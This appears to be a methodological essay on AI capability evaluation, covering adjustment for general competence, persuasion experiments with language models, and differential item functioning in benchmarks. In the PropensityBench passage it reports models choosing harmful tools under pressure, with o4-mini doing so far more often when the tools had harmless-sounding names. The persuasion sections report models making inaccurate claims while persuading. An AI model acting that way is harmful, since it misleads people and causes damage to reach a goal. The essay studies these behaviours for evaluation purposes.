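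More data of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that a confounder and a mediator can produce identical correlations and that researchers use the same statistical test for both. Knowing the order of events helps more, because extra training cannot have caused a general score that the company measured beforehand. The company can therefore safely adjust for that earlier score instead of the later one.

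Evaluators should not subtract general competence when they want to know whether new models are more dangerous than old ones, because it is usually part of the dangerous ability or a means by which newer models acquire it. Adjustment makes more sense when they want to know whether a biology test measures anything that a general competence index does not.

### A zero residual is not zero danger

Overadjustment means adjusting for a variable in a way that makes an estimate worse. Suppose a company's newest model reaches 165 on the general index, up from 150, and its biology score rises from 55 to 77.5. The line in the earlier example predicts both biology scores exactly, so both residuals are zero. If models become dangerous at a biology score of 70, the new model has crossed the threshold. Its residual is zero because its score was predictable from the general index, but an attacker would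 still have a model that scores 77.5.

In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of this, in which a cause produces its whole effect through one mediator. Adjusting for the mediator then gives an estimated effect of exactly zero, however large the real effect is.

Smit and colleagues showed with simulated data that adjusting for a mediator can make an effect look larger, although researchers often assume it can only make the effect look smaller. In their simulation, education lowered women's risk of breast cancer by making them less likely to smoke, but raised it in other ways. Overall, the risk was 2 percentage points higher for women with more education. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points.

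Adjusting for general competence can also reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a new training method adds 12 points to a model's hacking score by making the model more competent, but takes away 4 by making it refuse more often. The score rises by 8 points, but after the adjustment the method appears to lower it by 4. A company that looked only at the adjusted figure would think the method had made its model safer.

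A hidden cause, such as cleaner training data, can distort the comparison further if it also improves both general competence and hacking. Among equally competent models, those trained without the new method probably had cleaner data, or they would not have kept up. The cleaner data also makes them better at hacking, so the method looks less helpful for hacking than it is.

### Errors in the measure of competence

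Even when adjustment is appropriate, no test measures general competence perfectly, so adjusting for a test score leaves some of it in the results. Suppose a biology score and a hacking score each correlate 0.90 with true general competence and have nothing else in common. They then correlate 0.81 with each other, and adjusting for true general competence would reduce this to zero. Adjusting for a test with a reliability of 0.80 leaves a partial correlation of 0.46, and even a reliability of 0.95 leaves 0.18. Evaluators might conclude that biology and hacking share a dangerous ability separate from general competence, when the remaining correlation comes entirely from general competence that the test failed to capture.

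Testing more models does not solve this. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) found that larger samples make such false discoveries more likely, because the leftover correlation becomes easier to detect. Its results also seemed to suggest that a moderately reliable measure could be worse than a very poor one. Zoh and colleagues traced this to an assumption that every measure improves at the same time. When only the index improves, the false correlation shrinks steadily.

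Even a reliable index can measure the wrong kind of competence. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the average of MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, and they caution that neither measures planning or tool use. A model that plans unusually well could therefore have a positive residual on a hacking test without any special talent for hacking.

Subtraction also magnifies chance errors. Suppose an evaluator puts a biology test and a general test on the same scale and subtracts one score from the other. For tests with reliabilities *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂ and a correlation of *r*₁₂, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the reliability of the difference as:

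(*r*₁₁ + *r*₂₂ − 2*r*₁₂) / (2 − 2*r*₁₂)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.95 and they correlate at 0.90, the reliability of the difference between them is (1.90 − 1.80) / (2 − 1.80), or 0.50. Half of the variation in the differences is error, compared with 5% for each test alone. The errors of the two tests add up, while most of the real variation cancels out because the tests share it. *The reliability paradox* identifies this loss of real variation as the main reason differences between closely related measures are unreliable.

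If a model's biology score is 9 points above its general score and the average gap is zero, the best estimate of the true gap is only 4.5 points. Using a regression residual instead hardly helps, because its reliability would be only 0.52. The difference between the two scores would have a reliability of about 0.88 if the tests correlated at only 0.60, but evaluators mostly want to adjust for general competence when the correlation is high.

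A reliability of 0.95 is a realistic assumption. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, every test with many items had a reliability of at least 0.96, measured by comparing one half of its items with the other.

Low reliability can mean that the tests are bad, but according to *Beyond classical metrics*, it can also mean that the true differences hardly vary from model to model. If every model is about 5 points better at biology than at other subjects, even a perfect test would find almost no variation in that gap. Evaluators should therefore also report the likely error in points, because an error of 1 point is small next to a gap of 5 even when reliability is low.

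### When every model passes the general test

Adjusting for general competence requires a general test on which the models' scores differ. In the earlier 40-item example, models at abilities 3 and 4 both score close to 100%, so evaluators who adjust with that test treat them as practically equal. Any lead the stronger model has in biology then looks like a special skill in biology, although it may come entirely from general competence that the test can no longer measure. A saturated general test could cause similar false alarms about other dangerous capabilities.

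Ceilings on other tests can also lower the adjusted correlation. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task a model completes, with a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. With one kind of jailbreak, 11 of the 22 models refused every request and so got a perfect score. Averaging over three kinds left no model with a perfect score, and the partial correlation with AgentHarm, adjusted for academic knowledge, rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

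### Too few models, too closely related

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues reported a correlation that disappeared when they added models. They compared each model's safety on AgentHarm with the share of harmless records it correctly cleared on R-Judge. Across the first seven models the rank correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models that avoided harmful tasks also tended to wrongly flag harmless behaviour. Across 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

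The larger figure was also unstable. Leaving out each developer's models in turn gave values from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they give less information than the same number of unrelated models. For example, if 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and results from the same developer correlate at 0.6, the 20 models give about as much information for estimating an average as seven independent ones.

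Public leaderboards have far more models, but many of them are near-duplicates. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and had 591 left after removing redundant ones. Kearns also doubts that AI models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in private tests, and the available models change much faster than any human population. A correlation among this year's models may therefore not hold among next year's.

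Wang and colleagues also tested whether safety scores predicted success at the retail tasks mentioned earlier. After they adjusted for academic knowledge, no safety score was detectably related to success, and the strongest partial correlation was −0.23.

With only 18 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between the safety scores and task success. It had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, but would have detected a true correlation of 0.4 only about a third of the time. The researchers therefore do not claim that the two are unrelated.

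The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is the strongest adjusted result in the audit. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they should agree, and academic knowledge does not explain their agreement. The likely range, allowing for the small number of developers, was 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no AgentHarm score, and the range included zero under the least favourable assumptions about those missing scores.

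One response to the shortage of models is to test each model under many conditions. Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models in ten languages, which gave them 100 combinations of model and language. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test correlated at 0.84 with how often the models noticed cultural mistakes.

Choi and colleagues then adjusted the scores for each model's average and each language's average. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, noticed 60.4% of the mistakes on average, and the ten models together did 12.2 points worse in Hindi than they did overall, so Qwen's expected score in Hindi was 48.2%. It scored 41.0%, a difference of −7.2 points. With all the scores on both tests adjusted this way, the differences on one test had a correlation of only 0.23 with those on the other.

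So most of the original correlation came from overall differences between models and between languages. Models showed little sign of noticing many more mistakes in the languages where their knowledge scores were unusually high. Choi and colleagues conclude that general language ability alone does not explain the differences in safety.

The adjusted figure is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. A model's average includes its general competence, so if competence makes models more observant, the adjustment removed that effect too. Average knowledge scores also varied little between languages, from 84.4% to 89.2%. Each model answered 500 questions per language, so chance alone could move a score by a point or two, and this probably accounts for part of the variation left after the adjustment.

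### Changing one ability at a time

Adjusting for general competence is an attempt to approximate a comparison that a developer could make directly. The developer could take several copies of one model, train half on hazardous biology and half on the same amount of unrelated text, and give them all a biology test and a general test. Because the copies start out identical, differences in size, developer or earlier competence cannot explain a gap between the two groups. If the biology training raises the biology score by 15 points and leaves the general score unchanged, a model can improve at hazardous biology without improving in general competence. That would be true even if the two scores correlated at 0.95 across every model on the market.

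Reversing the experiment tests whether general competence contributes to skill at biology. If training in mathematics and programming raises both general competence and the biology score, it probably does. This would be evidence for Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which developers can hardly improve one ability without improving the rest. Researchers can also change a single ability by training models to persuade, making them unlearn hazardous knowledge, or filtering that knowledge out of the training data.

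Intervention gives stronger evidence than adjustment because researchers know what they changed and don't need a perfect measure of general competence to remove the influence of everything that came before the training. They still need good tests to measure the training's effects. Training may teach a model the format of the biology test but little biology, so researchers should use several kinds of test. The general test must also be hard enough to show a change.

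A failure to separate two abilities is harder to interpret. The biology training may have included so much chemistry and statistics that it improved the model at everything, and a different set of texts might have changed only its ability in biology.

Researchers can also change the test instead of the model. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to measure a model's inclination to cause harm separately from its ability to do so. They give a model a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, and tell it that either would complete the task. The safe tool then keeps returning system errors while pressures such as a deadline or a shortage of resources increase. The harmful tool supplies the dangerous ability, so the model's choice depends much less on its own skill.

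In one comparison, Sehwag and colleagues changed only the names of the harmful tools, keeping their functions and warnings the same. OpenAI's o4-mini chose these tools 15.8% of the time when their names sounded harmful and 59.3% when their names sounded harmless. General competence can't explain this gap, because the same model produced both results.

Evaluators can sometimes supply the fluency in this way, though not the dangerous ability, because that is what the test has to measure. In the example at the start of this section, editors could complete the oldest model's unfinished articles, and evaluators could then show all three models' articles to randomly chosen readers. If the oldest model's articles then also move readers by 8 points, the newer models' lead came from completing the task more often. The editors would have to avoid adding their own arguments, or the experiment would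 partly measure how persuasive the editors are.

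## Persuasion: does a larger model persuade better, or only complete the task?

Persuasion is a good place to try these methods because a survey can directly measure whether a model's writing changed people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a survey in April and May 2024 to test whether larger models persuade better, and reported the results in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

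The researchers tested 24 language models, 22 of which were openly available and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave these 22 the same extra training in following instructions, so that differences in this training would not distort the comparison. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models at the time. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American political issues, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages.

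The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one AI message, one message written by people, or nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100. A message's persuasive effect is the difference between its readers' average answer and that of the people who read nothing.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Larger models did better, by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore adds no more than going from 1 billion to 10 billion. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human messages.

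Predictions of how persuasive larger models would be depend on which curve is used. The logarithmic curve adds 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, without limit. An S-shaped curve, which fitted the data slightly better, predicts that a model ten times the size of the largest tested would gain less than 1 point, and a model a hundred times the size only 1.25. The evidence for this flattening is modest. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result, the average error was 1.40 for the S-shaped curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one. The top end of both curves also depends on the two commercial models, whose sizes the researchers had to guess and whose developers trained them differently from the rest.

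### Scoring whether a message did its job

To find out why larger models persuaded more, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the messages' length, vocabulary, readability, and use of moral and emotional language. None of these significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. They also checked whether each message did what the prompt had asked, and this much cruder measure did predict persuasiveness.

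The researchers called this measure task completion. A message earned one point if its spelling, punctuation and grammar were mostly correct, one if it was mostly about the assigned issue, and one if it mostly argued for the assigned side. Two of the researchers independently scored 200 messages and agreed on 581 of the 600 judgments, and a third settled the rest. GPT-4 matched the final scores 96% of the time, so they used it to score every message. Its agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, on which side a message took.

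According to the fitted curve, models that averaged 2 points or less did not persuade anyone, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both scored the maximum of 3. When the researchers added task completion to their analysis of model size, the effect of size shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion remained significant.

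The obvious interpretation is that small models fail to persuade because they write unusable messages, and that making a model larger adds little once its messages are usable. The average score is an imprecise test of this, because very different models can get the same average. A model that writes perfect messages two thirds of the time and gibberish the rest would average 2. If its perfect messages were as persuasive as a large model's, it should have about two thirds of the large model's effect. A model whose messages are all well written and on topic but argue for the wrong side would also average 2, but it should have no effect or a negative one. The share of messages that score all three points would separate these cases better.

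### How far task completion explains the advantage

The researchers registered their analysis of model size before collecting the data, but not their analysis of task completion. Anyone who tests enough features may find one that predicts the results by chance. That is unlikely here, because the researchers widened their margins of error to account for the number of features, and it would be surprising if incoherent messages persuaded people.

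A more serious problem is that the experiment randomized which message each person read, but not model size or task completion. It therefore gives good evidence of how persuasive each model's messages were, but much weaker evidence of why. A small model that strays from its assigned side probably also argues poorly when it stays on it. Task completion would then predict persuasiveness partly because it correlates with argument quality, which the researchers did not measure. Adjusting for task completion would attribute some of the effect of better arguments to task completion.

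Arguing for the assigned side is also arguably part of persuading, not just a condition for it. Suppose a model argues for the assigned side in 80% of its messages, moving readers 8 points toward it, and for the opposite side in the other 20%, moving them 8 points away. Its average effect is 4.8 points. A successor that always argues for the assigned side has an average effect of 8 points, even if each message moves readers no further than before. As with coherence, whether that counts as a gain in persuasion depends on how the evaluators define the term.

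The loss of statistical significance doesn't show that size has no effect of its own. Larger models nearly always completed the task more often, so the 24 models provide few comparisons between models that differ in size but not in completion. With so few comparisons, the estimate will be imprecise and could miss a moderate effect of size.

Task completion cannot explain any difference in persuasiveness between models that all score 3. Later models could still become more persuasive through better arguments, more facts or a better understanding of the reader. A 200-word message leaves little room for these, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have persuasive abilities that such a short text could not reveal.

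The preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) attributes larger models' persuasive advantage to task completion more confidently than the published version, which uses the same data. The preprint's abstract says task completion "appears to account for" the advantage, while the published abstract calls it only a "potential mediator". The published version also drops the preprint's statement that size seems to increase persuasiveness only to the extent that it improves task completion. Both versions warn readers to treat the inference cautiously, but the published one adds that task completion might merely be correlated with the real cause. Anyone who cites the preprint for the claim that larger models persuade better only because they are more coherent is relying on wording that the researchers later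 abandoned.

The simplest way to improve the analysis would be to compare only messages with all three points. Other researchers could do this, since all 720 messages are public. They would have to compare messages on the same issues, because the effect of model size varied a good deal by issue. It was small for affirmative action and much larger for the privatisation of veterans' healthcare.

### Gains that fluency does not explain

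*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports later experiments that varied the models and their instructions directly. The researchers had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. As before, the researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared them with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

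They tried several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of the older one (August 2024) | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
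| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers conclude that post-training (the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text) and prompting matter more than scale or personalisation. They report gains of up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting. The 27% is a rise in the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

Task fluency is a poor explanation for most of these gains. The same model received the basic prompt in some conversations and the prompt to use facts in others, so its size, training and general competence didn't change. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, and a model as capable as the older one rarely drifts off topic or argues for the wrong side. Yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was more than twice the estimated gain from ten times the computing power.

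The gains from picking replies are harder to interpret. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a version of GPT-4o, trained on records of 56,283 conversations, chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. The replies still came from the same model, but choosing among them can also weed out confused ones, which would improve fluency. This may partly explain why the method helped open models much more than commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were more consistent, which left less to choose between. Even so, the method made Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

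Prompting reveals an ability the model already had, so the gain from it is not growth in the usual sense, though it shows that unequal elicitation could distort a trend by more than 2 points. The newer GPT-4o is a clearer case of growth, but OpenAI has not published what it changed, and the new training may have raised the model's general competence as well as its persuasiveness.

The experiments also leave the effect of size partly unexplained. Among open models with the same post-training, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Better coherence could account for some of this rise, since the smallest of these models had only half a billion parameters. Among commercial models the estimate was only 0.32 points, with a plausible range of −1.18 to 1.85, so the data are compatible with no effect of scale or with one as large as among the open models.

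The more persuasive methods often made the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition. The false claims themselves did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since one model told to invent information made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

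### Newer models and the number of claims

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants, in which seven models from 2025 argued about the minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. Only one conversation contained a refusal. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 16.7% of participants on the minimum wage and Grok 4 persuaded 10.7%, after subtracting the result for people who had no such conversation. Each figure has a standard error of 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Willingness can't explain it, and coherence probably can't either, since both models were far more capable than those that had lost points for task completion in 2024.

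Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive, but their experiments only weakly support this. They did not measure general capability, and their evidence of progress is that the models they tested beat campaign advertisements, while an older model in an earlier study had not. The advertisements were also short videos, whereas the models held conversations, so part of the models' advantage may come from the conversational format.

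Evidence is mixed on whether conversations persuade better than single messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear difference in a much larger study. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 3 points more. A test that uses only single messages can therefore miss a good part of a model's persuasive ability.

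The latest experiments compare AI with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and were paid to research the issues beforehand. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI models also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. Across all the experiments, the models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

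To test where this advantage came from, the researchers made the models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. They then did no better than debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching with the AI.

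The same models were tested with and without the limits, so the drop cannot come from a difference in competence or coherence. The drop suggests that most of the AI advantage over experts comes from how much the models can write in the time available. Whether that counts as persuasive skill depends on the use. A propagandist gets the full benefit of long, instant replies in a chat window, but the advantage may mostly disappear in a text message or a short post. The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

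Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims is therefore a promising candidate for the mechanism, but this is a correlation between group averages, and the groups differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues found little support for this mechanism. Using sources and numbers was almost unrelated to changes of opinion, and a prompt to use information cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points while slightly increasing Claude's. They tested only two issues and rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims, which may explain some of the disagreement.

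### What a persuasion test can reach

These experiments measure several different things, all called persuasion. A developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous has to decide which one matters, because a test of one may be weak evidence about another.

| Construct | What a test has to record |
|---|---|
| Attitude change from one message | Opinions after reading it, compared with a control group |
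| Attitude change from dialogue | Opinions after a live conversation |
| Lasting attitude change | The same people's opinions weeks or months later |
| Changed behaviour | Something people do, such as signing or paying |
| Manipulation | How the model changed people's minds, as well as how far |
| Willingness to attempt harmful persuasion | How often the model tries when asked, or without being asked |

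The 2024 experiment with 24 models reached only attitude change from one message. Most of the later ones measured opinions immediately after a dialogue.

Much of that immediate change fades. *The levers of political persuasion* reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their study of expert persuaders. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A gap of several points between two models on the day of a test could therefore shrink to well under a point by the next year, unless people keep talking to the models. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

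Changes in behaviour need to be tested separately from changes in opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required them to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Prompting the AI to use information was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

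With so few conditions, only a strong correlation would have been statistically significant (above about 0.5 with 15 conditions and 0.7 with eight). The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect. A moderate relationship is therefore still possible, though the researchers plausibly explain why it might be weak. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Changing minds and getting supporters to act may be different skills. If so, a rise in one would be poor evidence of a rise in the other.

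The donation results are another reason not to rely on one measure. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

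Manipulation differs from other persuasion in its means, such as deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. An opinion survey alone cannot detect it, because an honest argument and a lie that each move opinion by 5 points get the same score. Asking participants whether they were lied to helps little. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. The researchers also checked the claims, which can detect false statements but not pressure or flattery.

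Google DeepMind (2026) measures whether a model's manipulation works (efficacy) and how often the model attempts it (propensity). The experiment compares people who talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, people who talk to a model without such instructions, and people who use no AI. It records both what people believe and what they do. It is the broadest of the tests described here, and it reports efficacy and propensity separately.

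The other experiments provide little evidence about whether models would attempt harmful persuasion. Nearly all the models agreed to argue about the minimum wage or the electoral college, but these are ordinary political topics, and a model that agrees to argue about them could still refuse to help with fraud.

### How developers treat persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its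 products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The removal drew criticism. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he had considered the persuasion category one of the best parts of the earlier version and had wanted other companies to adopt one. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

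OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document lists harmful manipulation, including the use of models for influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three tiers of capability each for cyber-offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

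A good argument for monitoring is that the harm from an influence campaign depends heavily on how many people it reaches, which no test of a model can measure. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion. But a company can monitor only the models it runs. It would not see somebody using an open model trained to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show that such a model may need few resources. Without a threshold, no test result would oblige OpenAI to add protections before it releases a more persuasive model.

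Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes situations. The company still described the level as exploratory in March 2026, and it kept harmful manipulation among the misuse risks in version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026.

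Google's definition requires more than most of the experiments measured. It covers changes in behaviour as well as belief, and signing a petition or donating £1 involves much lower stakes than the decisions it concerns. A model that moved opinions by 15 points in a survey might nearly meet the definition or fall far short of it. To find out, evaluators would need to test what people do when the choice matters to them, using substitutes that are realistic enough to be informative without exposing participants to unethical risks.

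## Differential item functioning: comparing models of equal ability on single items

Unlike persuasion experiments, which measure changes of opinion, tests of knowledge and technical skill usually have an answer key, so evaluators can compare models question by question as well as by total score. Two models with the same total may have answered different questions correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a large set of reasoning puzzles. OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models with 70 billion parameters each, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one did better on questions about adjective order and the other on logical deduction.

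An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having equal measured ability. Educational testers use DIF to find exam questions that work differently for, say, boys and girls with the same knowledge. With AI models, the groups might be models from two developers, or models with and without refusal training.

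Two groups of models can score differently on an item that has no DIF. Suppose 90% of strong models and 30% of weak ones answer a question correctly, whichever company made them. If 80% of company A's models are strong but only 20% of company B's are, A's models will get the question right 78% of the time and B's 42%. The item has no DIF despite the 36-point gap. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found a real case in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The 48 commercial models passed 78% of the items on average and the 33 open ones passed 51%. Once the researchers compared models of equal refusal ability, no item showed significant DIF.

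An item can show DIF without being unfair. Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in *Differential Item Functioning* that specialists should inspect flagged items. The specialists may find a confusing phrase, or they may find that the question is sound and the groups really differ in what it asks about.

### One item, step by step

Suppose evaluators suspect that refusals are lowering scores on one question about a dangerous virus. They have 60 models without refusal training and 60 with it. They score each model on its other answers and use those scores to sort the models into three bands, each with 20 models from each group. These are the numbers of right answers to the suspect question:

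| Band | Without refusal training | With refusal training | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 2.7 |
| Middle | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 2.9 |
| High | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 3.0 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method compares the groups within each band and then combines the results. It uses odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the low band the odds are 8/12 for the models without refusal training and 4/16 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7. To combine the bands, let *A* and *B* be the right and wrong answers of the models without refusal training in one band, *C* and *D* those of the models with it, and *N* the number of models in the band. The common odds ratio is:

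*α* = Σ(*AD*/*N*) / Σ(*BC*/*N*)

In this example it equals (3.20 + 3.85 + 2.25) / (1.20 + 1.35 + 0.75), or about 2.8. Without DIF it would be close to 1.

Testers often convert this ratio to the delta scale of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The result is about −2.4, and the minus sign means that the item favours the models without refusal training. ETS sorts items into three classes, whose rules Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out:

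| Class | Delta, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|
| A (negligible) | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B (intermediate) | At least 1 and significantly different from 0, but short of class C |
| C (large) | At least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

The item's delta is −2.4 with a standard error of about 1.0, so its plausible range is −4.4 to −0.5. The item is in class B because this range excludes 0 but includes −1, even though a delta of −2.4 is large enough for class C. With the same proportions of right answers, the evaluators would need about 80 models in each group to put the item in class C.

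*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) argues against relying on outdated cut-offs and notes that different DIF methods can give conflicting results for the same item. An evaluator learns more from the delta and its range than from the letter category.

### When the gap changes with ability

The odds ratio in the example is nearly the same in every band, which is called uniform DIF. In item response theory, this means the item is harder for one group than for the other. In non-uniform DIF, the odds ratio changes with ability because the item also separates strong from weak models more sharply in one group.

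The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose the models without refusal training had given 6, 10 and 14 right answers in the three bands, and the models with it had given 10 in each. The models without refusal training would be behind in the low band and ahead by the same amount in the high band, so the common odds ratio would be exactly 1.

Logistic regression can detect this. It predicts the chance *P* of a right answer from a model's score on the other items, its group (0 or 1), and the product of the two:

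ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × score + *β*₂ × group + *β*₃ × score × group

A non-zero *β*₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. If *β*₃ is zero, *β*₂ measures uniform DIF. With the bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, the example gives *β*₁ = 0.85, *β*₂ = 0 and *β*₃ = −0.85. For models with refusal training, the effect of the score is *β*₁ + *β*₃ = 0, so greater ability does not help them with this item. One possible reason is that more able models recognise the dangerous topic more often and refuse, which offsets what they gain by knowing more. However, with only 120 models, *β*₃ narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level.

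### Choosing the anchor items

Both methods need anchor items, which work the same way in the two groups, because otherwise nobody can tell which models are equally able. In the worked example, the models' other answers served as the anchor.

Wallin and Huang illustrate the effect of a bad anchor with five items whose true differences between the groups are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. Suppose these are biology questions and the answers to the last two have leaked into the training data of newer models. An analyst who chooses the fifth question as the anchor forces its difference to zero, which makes the newer models look 0.8 units more able than they are. The three clean questions then seem 0.8 units harder for them, and the fourth, which leaked, seems 0.2 units harder. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so collecting more answers to these questions would not show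 which is right.

One solution is to assume that most items are sound and choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences, which in this simple case means setting the median difference to zero. The median of the five differences is 0, so the method recovers the correct scale. If three of the five questions had leaked, with differences of 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6 and the two clean questions would look like the faulty ones.

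Another approach, called purification, removes the flagged items, matches the models again on the remaining ones, and repeats until the set of remaining items stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that the final set may still contain faulty items. The procedure is circular because it uses the items to estimate ability and then uses those estimates to judge the items.

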